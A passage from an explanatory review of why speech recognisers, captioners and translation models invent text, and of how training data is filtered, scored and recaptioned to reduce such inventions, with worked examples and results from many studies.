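Speech recognisers also invent more when the audio differs from their training audio. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recognisers on recordings that included audiobooks, meetings, court hearings and medical consultations. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each transcript with the correct one and label whether it contained a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose with a dataset's distance from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with a correlation of 0.91.

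The best evidence for this explanation comes from a version of the speech model HuBERT that learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech. Its training transcripts come from books that people read aloud, so they should match the audio well. The model hallucinated on 0.1% of LibriSpeech test clips and 29.5% of clips from meetings. The figures for Whisper large-v3 were 0.3% and 10.1%.

However, some of these errors may be mishearings. For example, Atwany and colleagues classify transcribing "probably i i had asthma" as "What about Erasmus?" as a hallucination. GPT-4o mini, which judged the errors from the transcripts alone, agreed with human judges in 60% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 71%. HuBERT chooses letters for short slices of sound instead of writing one word after another, so many of its errors on meetings are probably garbled rather than fluent.

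The correlation is especially hard to interpret for Whisper because it is based on distance from LibriSpeech, which may be very different from distance from Whisper's own training data. Meetings are also noisier than audiobooks and would be harder to transcribe even for a model trained on many of them.

### When expectations outweigh the input

A model may have the right information and still follow a more familiar pattern. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Many had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

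The team also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious cue points to the wrong answer. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to how often each association occurs in the training text. Their proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the model's preference between the two candidates, so it describes what happens when a model ignores the evidence but not why it does so. Their experiments are still relevant to captioners and recognisers, because strong associations can come from true sentences. A captioner trained on thousands of correct captions about people at tables may predict a table even if none of its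 training captions were wrong.

### Would perfect data be enough?

Kalai and colleagues argue that it would not. Their theorem compares writing answers with the easier task of recognising valid ones. For a model trained on text without errors, it states that

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here m is the error rate from using the model's own probabilities to separate valid answers from random wrong ones in an equal mix. V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. δ is small for a well-calibrated model.

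If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can only guess which date is valid, so m is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the training texts always give a date, a model with a small δ will get nearly all such birthdays wrong.

The bound is weaker when the input determines the answer. With clear speech, it is easy to tell the correct transcript from a random one, so m is near zero and the theorem allows a very low error rate. The same is true of music without singing, if the model can recognise it and has learned from empty transcripts. The theorem therefore helps explain why models guess at mumbled words or speakers' names, but not why they produce subtitle credits over music.

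The other part of their argument concerns grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each question twice and give no answer if the two attempts disagreed. This simple remedy reduced wrong answers but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. In an article for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues add that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

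Word error rate gives speech recognisers a similar incentive to guess, because a wrong guess at an unclear word counts as one error, the same as leaving the word out, and sometimes the guess is right. A guess scores worse than writing nothing only where nobody spoke.

Grading has a more direct effect when developers train a model to raise its score. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after training to raise their CIDEr scores. Inventions became more common in three of them, in one case rising from 8.4% to 13.6% of captions. They were unchanged in the fourth and slightly less common in the fifth. But Wang and Sennrich also trained on an overlap score, and their model invented less. An imperfect score can evidently still help a model that often ignores its input altogether.

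### Telling the causes apart

The wording of an invention can rule out some explanations. Unfamiliar input, exposure bias and strong expectations can all make a model stop following its input, but the words it writes instead usually come from its training texts. An invented subtitler's credit suggests that the model trained on mismatched pairs, because almost no correct transcript contains one. An invented warning about driving doesn't suggest this, since it could have come from a correctly translated medicine leaflet.

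Unfamiliar input and mismatched pairs also lead to opposite predictions about extra training data. If a model invents because a kind of input is new to it, more examples of that kind should help, whereas examples with the wrong texts should make it worse. Raunak and colleagues' 21,000 mismatched pairs made the model more familiar with sentences like the probes, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the inventions in English rose from none to as many as nine, not counting looping and memorised outputs.

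The effect of a wider search is weaker evidence about the cause. One of Wang and Sennrich's models produced inventions in 27% of cases with greedy decoding and in 39% when the search kept 50 candidates, an increase they link to exposure bias. But a wider search also made Ott and colleagues' models copy their source more often, and there the cause was noise in the data. In Rohrbach and colleagues' captioners, a wider search generally reduced inventions after ordinary training.

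Often one cause makes the model stop relying on its input, and another determines what it writes instead. For example, background noise may make speech hard to recognise, and a speech recogniser may then output a subtitle credit it learned from its training data. Removing the credits from the data would prevent that particular output, but the recogniser might still invent something else.

A model's inventions, whatever their cause, can also become mismatched pairs when another model trains on them. This may have happened when Whisper large-v3 was trained on transcripts from large-v2.

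## How are mismatched pairs found and removed, and what does filtering cost?

A filter gives every training pair an alignment score and discards the pairs that score too badly. It will keep some mismatched pairs and discard some good ones. If it keeps a share a of the grounded pairs and a share b of the mismatched pairs, the mixture formula gives a new share of mismatched pairs for that kind of input:

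ε′ = bε / (bε + a(1 − ε))

In the earlier example of music from closing credits, 40% of the clips had mismatched text. A filter that keeps 80% of the good pairs and 10% of the bad ones lowers that share to 8%. But if the filter keeps only 5% of the clips with an empty transcript, because its designers think audio without words is useless for training, the share rises to 57%, even though the filter still removes 90% of the bad pairs. A filter can therefore improve a collection as a whole and still make a model more likely to invent text over music.

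### Comparing two transcripts

For speech, the simplest check is to run a recogniser on the audio and compare its transcript with the uploaded one. In *OLMoASR*, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI used this check, among others, to cut 3 million hours of English web audio to 1 million. Splitting the recordings into segments left 2.4 million hours. The team then kept only recordings where software identified both the speech and the text as English, which left 2 million.

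For the remaining pairs, the researchers calculated the word error rate between the uploaded transcript and a machine transcript. They limited this rate to 50% for whole recordings and 70% for single segments. They also tried two filters that take less computation and look only at the text. One drops transcripts that are mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case, a common sign of machine output. The other drops transcripts in which any line exactly repeats the previous one.

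To compare the filters, the team trained their smallest model on the data each one kept and averaged its word error rate over 14 sets of short recordings. Each row below is a separate test that starts from the same 2 million hours.

| Filter | Hours left | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Unusual capitalisation | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| Repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
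| Repeated lines and mostly capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines and either kind of capitalisation | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
| Comparison with a machine transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

Comparing transcripts worked best, although it discarded 54.8% of the data. The repeated-line filter worked almost as well without using the audio. A model trained on repeated lines may learn to repeat itself, and every extra word counts as an error, so part of the improvement may come from models inventing fewer words. However, the error totals don't separate extra words from misheard ones. The test recordings also all contain speech, so the experiment doesn't show what the models output during silence.

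Removing those hours seems to have done little harm to accuracy. The team trained a slightly larger model on different amounts of the filtered data, from 50,000 to 1 million hours, while keeping the amount of training constant. The twentyfold increase in data lowered the word error rate by only 2.1 percentage points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones.

This kind of comparison can miss a subtitle credit. Suppose a ten-minute video has 1,500 spoken words, and its subtitles are perfect except for the added five-word credit "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". The word error rate for the whole recording is 0.3%. If the last segment has 20 spoken words before the music starts, the segment's error rate is 25%, far below the 70% limit, so the credit stays in the training data. If the segment contains only music, the error rate can't be calculated because the correct transcript has no words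 to divide by, so the filter needs a separate rule.

### Scoring a text against the sound

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) can score a text without writing a second transcript. A CTC model divides the audio into short slices and gives each slice a probability for every letter and for a blank, meaning that no new letter starts there. A path picks one symbol per slice. Merging neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks turns a path into text. With three slices, and "–" for a blank, five paths spell "hi": hhi, hii, –hi, h–i and hi–.

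The probability of a text y is the sum over all paths π that spell it:

P(y | x) = Σ_π Πₜ pₜ(πₜ | x)

where pₜ(πₜ | x) is the probability of the path's symbol in slice t. The score is −log P(y | x), so a lower score means a better fit.

Suppose a speaker says "hi" and the model gives these probabilities:

| Slice | h | i | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

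The five paths have a total probability of 69%, for a score of 0.37. If the audio is music and the model gives the blank 98% and each letter 1% in every slice, the text "hi" has a probability of 0.03% and a score of 8.1. Only the path of three blanks spells the empty transcript, which has a probability of 94% and a score of 0.06. CTC scores can therefore show that an empty transcript is correct, which a word error rate cannot.

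In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) applied CTC scoring to the YouTube collection that Peng and colleagues later filtered. They scored each subtitle line separately, so a credit on its own line gets a separate bad score. They found many badly aligned lines among the automatic captions, mostly from long stretches of music or background noise. Some subtitles described the scene, for example by noting laughter, instead of transcribing speech.

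Li, Takamichi and colleagues then trained recognisers on 100,000 lines each, using different limits. Tightening the limit from 16 to 2 steadily lowered the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added letters. Tightening it from 2 to 1 raised the rate from 14.7% to 14.8%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but they suggest that the strictest limit favours short lines with few words. Their test lines had also passed the filter, so this experiment can't show whether the recognisers invent text over music either.

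They did report added and missing letters separately when they compared models trained on human-uploaded subtitles and on automatic captions. With the human subtitles, added letters accounted for 3.2 percentage points of a 14.9% error rate. With the automatic captions, the error rate was 32.3%, of which added letters accounted for only 1.6 points and missing letters for 26.6. Training on the automatic captions of that time evidently led the model to skip speech more than to invent it.

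### Scoring translations

Translation filters often compare sentence vectors, as WikiMatrix did, and keep a pair if its vectors are close enough. Because some sentences are close to almost everything, many filters divide the pair's cosine similarity by the average cosine between each sentence and its nearest neighbours in the other language. A pair with a cosine of 0.80 and neighbours averaging 0.78 scores 1.03, while a pair with a cosine of 0.75 and neighbours averaging 0.50 scores 1.50.

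Two sentences can have similar vectors without being correct translations of each other, as many pairs in WikiMatrix do. An untranslated copy is an extreme case, because identical sentences have identical vectors and so a perfect cosine similarity. Copies did the most damage in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, so a filter that compares vectors also needs to check that each sentence is in the right language.

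Dual conditional cross-entropy, which Raunak's co-author Junczys-Dowmunt proposed in 2018, uses two translation models, A and B, trained on clean data in opposite directions. For a source sentence x and its supposed translation y, it calculates how surprising each sentence is given the other:

H_A(y | x) = −(1/|y|) log P_A(y | x)

H_B(x | y) = −(1/|x|) log P_B(x | y)

Here |y| and |x| are the numbers of tokens. The score combines the difference between the two values with their average:

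score = exp( −|H_A(y | x) − H_B(x | y)| − ½[H_A(y | x) + H_B(x | y)] )

It is close to 1 only if both values are low. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | H_A(y given x) | H_B(x given y) | Difference + average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 + 1.1 | 0.27 |
| Two unrelated sentences | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 + 5.5 | 0.0015 |
| Long sentence paired with "Thank you" | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 + 3.5 | 0.0006 |

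The last row shows why the score uses both directions. A stock phrase is fairly probable after almost any source, so model A alone would accept the pair. But model B can barely predict a long, specific sentence from "Thank you", and the large difference between the two values lowers the score. A speech filter that uses only the probability of the text given the audio can accept such pairs if its model gives stock phrases a high probability whatever the audio.

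A quality estimator is trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation, given the source but no correct translation for comparison. It can learn to give a lower score for a wrong name or number, an error that hardly changes a sentence vector. But people have mostly rated the output of translation systems, which rarely contains the menus and text labelled with the wrong language that are found in a web crawl, and many languages have few ratings or none.

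### From a CLIP threshold to trained filters

For images, the usual filter keeps a pair if its CLIP similarity, the cosine between the image and caption vectors, exceeds a threshold. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose CLIP turns a photograph of a concert crowd into the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). If every vector has length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position. For the first caption below, that is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.32.

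| Caption | Text vector | Similarity | Threshold 0.28 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crowd at a concert" | (0.20, 0.25, 0.95) | 0.32 | Keep | Keep |
| "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles, 2016" | (0.15, 0.25, 0.96) | 0.29 | Keep | Discard |
| "Free delivery on all orders" | (0.30, −0.10, 0.95) | 0.10 | Discard | Discard |

Both thresholds remove the unrelated text, but only the stricter one removes the partial mismatch. It would also remove any accurate captions that score 0.29.

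*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, used a filtering threshold of 0.30 for its set of 400 million pairs and 0.28 for the English part of its later set, LAION-5B. LAION-5B started from about 50 billion pairs, and roughly one in ten were kept.

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) compared filters in a controlled experiment. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs and trained new CLIP models on different selections of them, keeping the training procedure and the amount of training the same. They tested each model on 38 tasks, mostly classifying images and matching them with captions.

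| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule (English, above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Highest 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, limited to images like ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, so the benefit came from choosing better pairs, not from having fewer. When pairs were ranked by CLIP similarity, keeping about the top 30% worked best. The result in the last row partly reflects fitting the data to the test, because the selection rule and one of the main scores were both based on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

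*Data Filtering Networks* (2023) trained a CLIP model specifically to filter pairs, and judged each filter by the accuracy of a new model trained on the pairs it kept. A model that is good at recognising images is not necessarily a good filter by this measure. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a model trained on the largest dataset filtered this way reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

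Because the filtering networks evaluate each pair separately, they are fast enough for billions of pairs but can't detect when the same text appears under thousands of different images. Developers therefore need a separate search for duplicates to catch this boilerplate.

### Classifiers and self-filtering

More recent filters use language models that can read images. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the model Claude 3 Sonnet write four kinds of caption for real web images: unrelated to the image, seriously wrong, wrong in one detail, and accurate. They then trained a small model, UniFilter, to predict the kind of caption as a score from 0 to 3. On a GPU, UniFilter processes about as many pairs per second as a CLIP filter.

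Training on captions with one wrong detail should help UniFilter find errors that barely change a CLIP similarity score. But these captions contradict the image, while typical alt text adds a true place or date that the image doesn't show. None of the four quality levels represents captions with true but unsupported details, and the instructions for the best level call for captions rich in detail.

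Wang, Lin and colleagues also repeated the DataComp experiment with the 99.6 million pairs still available from one of its smaller pools. The average score was 25.7% without a filter, 31.5% with CLIP similarity, 34.3% with UniFilter and 34.5% with a data filtering network. A public version of the filtering network reached 31.3%, no better than CLIP similarity, which suggests that the data used to train a filter matters more than its design. Combining the pairs selected by UniFilter and the stronger filtering network gave the best result, 35.0%.

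Self-filtering needs no ready-made scorer. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) first trained a CLIP model on unfiltered data. They then used the partly trained model to score every pair, doubled the weight of the highest-scoring 30%, and continued training on the new mix. They repeated this for eight rounds. A pair that scores low because the model has not yet learned to match its image and text stays in the data at its normal weight and can move into the favoured group later.

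On DataComp's smallest pool, self-filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 9.0% to 9.6%. A new model trained on the final mix from the start reached 9.9%, about the same as a model trained on a mix chosen by OpenAI's much stronger CLIP model. These accuracies are low because the pool is tiny. The average across 38 tasks rose from 19.0% to between 19.2% and 19.7%, but these gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

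### Did filtering reduce invention?

Most of these experiments can't answer that question, because CLIP models match images with text but don't write text. Two other studies trained models that do. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate quality scores from Google's Gemini and used it to cut 20,000 web captions to 3,500. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a full curation process by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Besides filtering, the process removed duplicates, changed the mix of topics and added synthetic examples.

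| Study | Main measure | Test of invention |
|---|---|---|
| *OLMoASR* | Word error rate on speech | None |
| Li, Takamichi and colleagues | Character error rate on speech | Added letters, but only on speech |
| Gadre and colleagues | Accuracy on 38 image tasks | None |
| *Data Filtering Networks* | Accuracy on image tasks | None |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | Accuracy on 38 image tasks | None |
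| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on questions about images | Questions about absent objects |
| Toibazar and colleagues | Gemini's preference between captions | None |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | Accuracy on 20 benchmarks | 15 questions about absent things |

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested models on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in an image. The model trained on data selected by UniFilter scored 83.2%, compared with 82.9% for one trained on data selected by a filter based on CLIP vectors and 81.8% for one that skipped this stage of training. UniFilter's lead over the CLIP-based filter was larger on other questions about images, at 38.1% against 35.0%. But both filtered models were trained on the same captions and differed only in the filter used for longer web documents that mix text and images. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence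 about whether filtering captions reduces invention.

DatologyAI's test addresses the question more directly, but it has only 15 questions, all about things missing from the image. Asked for the time in a picture of people flying kites, with no clock in it, the model trained on uncurated data answered 10:10, the time watches usually show in advertisements. The model trained on curated data did better on seven questions, worse on four and equally well on the other four. That difference could easily be chance, and even a clear improvement would not show which part of the curation process was responsible.

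In Toibazar and colleagues' test, Gemini chose the caption from the model trained on filtered data for 59.4% of 500 images. Gemini was judging which caption better matched a reference text, so a caption could win without having fewer invented details. The same version of Gemini also produced the scores used to train the filter, so its judgments may have favored captions that reflected its own biases.

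Some indirect evidence links alignment scores to invention. *ClipTTT* (2026) reports that model-written captions with lower CLIP similarity tend to contain more hallucinated words. Some of those captions described images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so the correlation may be weaker for ordinary web captions. Peng and colleagues' speech model also stopped looping once they filtered its data by alignment score. But the best evidence that removing unsupported additions reduces invention is Dušek and colleagues' work on restaurant descriptions, where they corrected the inputs instead of discarding pairs.

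### Losing pairs that are hard but correct

A pair can get a low alignment score because the text is wrong or because the scorer is inaccurate on that kind of pair. A picture of an unusual instrument captioned with its correct name may score as low as a picture captioned with an advertisement. Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider this ambiguity the main unsolved problem in filtering.

Losing the discarded pairs matters more the longer a model trains. After training equivalent to one pass through DataComp's smallest pool, models trained only on the 30% that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest averaged 15.8%, compared with 13.5% for models trained on everything. After eight times as much training, the filtered models averaged 17.3% and the unfiltered ones 19.0%. By then the filtered models had trained on the same pairs many times, while the unfiltered ones were still learning from pairs that the filter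 would have discarded.

Mixing the selected pairs back into the full collection raised the average to 19.6% and did better on ImageNet than either set alone. But if the selected pairs count twice and the rest once, the mismatched pairs among the rest remain, and a captioner or recogniser will still learn some of their text. These accuracy tests don't measure that effect. Another way to keep hard pairs is to tell the model how well matched each pair is, as noise-aware captioners do.

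Toibazar and colleagues give a similar warning about their own filter, since Gemini preferred the caption from the unfiltered data in about 40% of cases. In speech, Chen and colleagues mostly got the best results from their later YouTube data when they didn't use a score-based filter. Filtering helps when the data contains many bad pairs, but a threshold that suited one collection may be too strict for another.

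Scoring also takes computing time, which DataComp's comparisons don't count. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that a developer could use that time for more training instead, though older, cheaper machines can do the scoring.

### Whose pairs pass the filter?

OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, and English pairs pass a CLIP filter far more often than pairs in other languages. Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's 30% rule to 12.8 million pairs and found that 48% of the English ones passed. English made up 35.5% of the texts before filtering, so these figures imply that it made up about 57% afterwards and that only about 20% of the pairs in other languages passed. Spanish, Dutch and French pairs passed more often than those in most other languages.

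Hong and colleagues also found differences between groups of people. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Among images with a single face, Amazon's face-recognition software labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of what was already scarce. But among younger faces, female ones passed more often, and when the team grouped faces by race, the group most similar to photographs of Black people had the highest pass rate.

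These rates do not prove that the filter made mistakes, because websites in some languages may have worse alt text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could explain part of the gap. They also used software to guess people's age, gender and race, and it often guesses wrong.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each, one selected by CLIP, one by a classifier they had trained on multilingual web data, and one at random. CLIP's selection gave the best results on standard tests such as ImageNet, whose content is mostly Western. But both filtered sets gave worse results than the random one on tests of cultural diversity, which include guessing the country where a household object was photographed. Since all three sets were in English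 and equally large, the filters must have removed useful pairs.

One remedy is to give scarce languages more weight. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised each of seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, to 1% of the training data. Results improved in these languages and fell only slightly in the common ones. But Maori had been 0.001% of the data, so each Maori pair, including any mismatched ones, then appeared about a thousand times as often. In Raunak and colleagues' translation experiment, a thousand copies of a wrong pair were enough for the model to memorise it.

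Developers can also translate captions into English instead of discarding them. *No Filter* (2024) compares models trained on two quality-filtered datasets, one of English pairs and one of pairs from around the world with their captions translated into English. The worldwide data raised accuracy on household objects from 46.1% to 48.3% and on landmarks from 28.2% to 30.7%. But it lowered the score for finding the right caption in COCO from 56.7% to 52.8%, so the better dataset depends on who will use the model.

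### The scorer's blind spots

A filter passes its scoring model's gaps in understanding on to the filtered dataset. OpenAI's CLIP does poorly on concepts that appeared after its training, including Covid-19 and the word game Wordle, so it is likely to give correct captions about them low scores. *LAION-5B* (2022) warns that cosine similarity is only a rule of thumb, and that filtering with it may reinforce CLIP's biases. The paper cites examples in which an offensive description of a person scored higher than a harmless one.

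CLIP also recognizes printed text, so a product photograph with "summer sale" printed across it can score high with the caption "summer sale", even though the caption doesn't describe the product. The caption is technically grounded, because the words are in the image, but such pairs teach a model to copy printed text and teach it less about what things look like. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite a study that got better results by removing the text from images before scoring them.

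A model that filters its own training data does not depend on an older model, but it can reinforce its own mistakes, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues also keep the full collection in the training data. Filters that score model-written captions face the same risk when they share a weakness with the model that wrote the captions, although *HalDec-Bench* (2026) finds that such filtering improves image-text matching in most cases.

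A recogniser that has already learned subtitle credits would be the worst scorer for detecting them. If the uploaded text over a few seconds of music is "thanks for watching", and the recogniser outputs the same phrase, the two transcripts match and the pair passes. A CTC model should make this mistake less often, because it has to match each letter to the sound. Searching for lines that recur across thousands of unrelated recordings would catch the phrase without processing any audio, but, like a blocklist, it would also flag recordings where a presenter really said it.

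## Can faulty text be replaced instead of discarded?

Discarding a pair because its text is faulty also discards the photograph or recording, which may be fine. Developers can instead keep the input and have a model write new text for it. This is called recaptioning for images, and for speech the new transcript is called a pseudo-label. In the mixture formula, filtering lowers ε(x) by removing mismatched pairs, while rewriting lowers it by making them grounded. Rewriting therefore helps only if the model's text is better grounded than the text it replaces.

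### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, first trained one model on a mix of web images with alt text and images that people had captioned. They then fine-tuned two copies of it on COCO's human-written captions, one to write captions (the captioner) and one to judge whether a text matches an image (the filter). The captioner wrote one new caption for every web image, and the filter checked both that caption and the original alt text, so an image could keep both texts, one or neither. The team then trained a new model on the surviving pairs and the human-captioned ones.

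One photograph came with the alt text "from bridge near my house", and the captioner's version, "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset", is an obvious improvement. For a picture of a castle, the captioner wrote "a large building with a lot of windows on it", which is better grounded than the alt text but much less informative, because it leaves out when the castle was built.

With 14 million images, rewriting and filtering together raised the CIDEr score from 102.2 to 105.1 on NoCaps, a captioning test that includes many objects missing from COCO. Either step alone raised it less, to 102.7 or 103.4. The higher scores mean only that the captions became more like human ones.

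The filter seems to work better when it is independent of the captioner. When the two models shared weights, the filter flagged only 8% of texts as noisy, compared with 25% when they were separate, and the CIDEr score fell to 103.5. Sharing weights probably made the filter miss some of the captioner's mistakes.

BLIP also needs human captions. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) points out that both its captioner and its filter depend on a clean dataset such as COCO.

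### Putting the names back

A captioner trained on COCO also learns to omit the details that COCO's captions omit. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of text for the same web images by training a model on each kind and testing each model on COCO captions and on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Training text | CIDEr, 10 million pairs | CIDEr, 50 million | CIDEr, 100 million | SEED-Bench accuracy |
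|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 48.7% |
| Captions generated by BLIP | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 | 43.2% |
| Random mix of the two | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | Not given |
| The two merged by a language model | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 | 49.8% |

Models trained on generated captions got much better CIDEr scores than models trained on alt text, but the benefit stopped growing at about 30 million pairs and then shrank. On SEED-Bench they did worse than models trained on alt text. Yu, Sun and colleagues blame the generated captions' simple wording and lack of names. In a sample of 10 million, the generated captions had about a fifth as many different three-word sequences as the alt text. In the published examples, models trained on generated captions used only general terms, while models trained on alt text named celebrities and places.

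Part of the cause is that captioners like BLIP's train partly on Conceptual Captions, where software had removed names from the alt text to keep models from generating unsupported ones. For example, it changed an alt text about Justin Timberlake at a 2017 festival in Tennessee to "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". A captioner trained on such text writes similarly generic captions, and the next model trains on them.

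CapsFusion merges the alt text with a generated caption. The team gave ChatGPT a million such pairs and told it to take the real-world details from the alt text and the sentence structure from the caption. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a smaller open model, to imitate ChatGPT's results and ran it on almost 128 million pairs. In 80 of 100 test cases, human raters judged the fine-tuned model's version at least as good as ChatGPT's.

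But the merging model receives only the two texts, so it can't check which details the image supports. In one example, ChatGPT combined an advertisement for a 2016 Bloomer horse trailer with a generated caption about a trailer in a parking lot, and the merged sentence kept the make and year. A model trained on that sentence might learn to recognise the make, but it would probably have to guess the year. CapsFusion therefore repairs badly written text but keeps many partial mismatches by design.

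Rewriting is riskier still when the language model has only the alt text. Yu, Sun and colleagues tested this with 10 million pairs and got a CIDEr score of 71.6, compared with 75.1 for the untouched alt text. From the alt text "Wedding Day Blackboard", the model described a romantic photograph of two people, but the picture shows a sign asking guests for advice.

Generated captions can also be repetitive. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), generated captions for Facebook and Instagram videos improved search but made a model worse at classifying videos. The researchers suspected repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions, and had a small language model rewrite them "vividly". That removed the repetition, but a model asked to write vividly about a video it can't see could easily add details the video doesn't contain.

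### Reducing errors in generated captions

*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often generated captions are wrong. GPT-4o split each caption into visual details and checked each detail against the image. A caption counted as error-free if GPT-4o found nothing wrong. The table compares 1,000 captions from each of three datasets, including a recaptioned version of DataComp's images.

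| Dataset | Words per caption | Details per caption | Wrong details | Error-free captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | 24 | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 49 | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' dataset | 103 | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

Measuring the share of captions without errors favours short captions, which have fewer details to get wrong. CapsFusion's captions come close to the new dataset's by that measure, although their details are more than three times as likely to be wrong.

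Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that wrote error-free captions for 48.3% of a test set of images from the Chinese web. They first fine-tuned it on 43,408 captions that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Their instructions were stricter than CapsFusion's, allowing GPT-4o to add a name from an image's title only if the image supported it.

The team then used direct preference optimization, the method Banerjee and colleagues applied to radiology reports. The model wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images, and an automatic critic picked the best and worst. The team balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected captions because the model could otherwise have learned to avoid errors by writing less. When progress slowed, they repeated the process with new captions from the improved model, which added 3.4 percentage points. The final rate was 77.9%.

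They then trained new models on 20 million pairs of each kind and applied the same test to those models' captions. The average in the last column covers 15 tests, mostly questions about images, diagrams and documents.

| Training captions | Error-free output | Error-free output after further fine-tuning | Average on 15 tests, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 53.1 |
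| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 43.6% | 52.1 |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1% | 66.2% | 58.3 |
| Improved model | 73.9% | 71.9% | 59.4 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that cleaner captions reduce invention. Both sets of captions come from versions of the same model, and the set with fewer errors produced a student that made fewer errors. The comparison is imperfect because the improved captions also contain more outside knowledge. The high first figure for alt text may only mean that a model trained on short texts writes short captions. After fine-tuning, the alt text figure fell to the lowest of the four.

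Reducing caption errors mattered less for general ability. Replacing alt text with the original Qwen2-VL-7B captions produced about five of the six points gained, even though roughly half of that model's captions contained an error in the earlier test. About half of the remaining point comes from the invention test, which is one of the 15 tests.

### How well models find the errors

These results rely on GPT-4o to notice mistakes. *HalDec-Bench* tests that ability with about 104,000 sentences from model-written captions, each of which people had labelled correct or incorrect. The model under test scores each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the image. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct sentence scores higher than a random incorrect one (50% for guessing).

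| Model judging the captions | Captions by ShareGPT4V | Captions by GPT-4o | Captions by GPT-5 | Average for eight captioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

BLIP, which many developers have used to filter web pairs, barely beats guessing at detecting errors in modern captions. Stronger models do much better, but they have more trouble with captions from strong captioners. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT4V, an older captioner, and its errors were harder to detect. Newer models may detect more of these errors, but the errors will probably become subtler as captioners improve.

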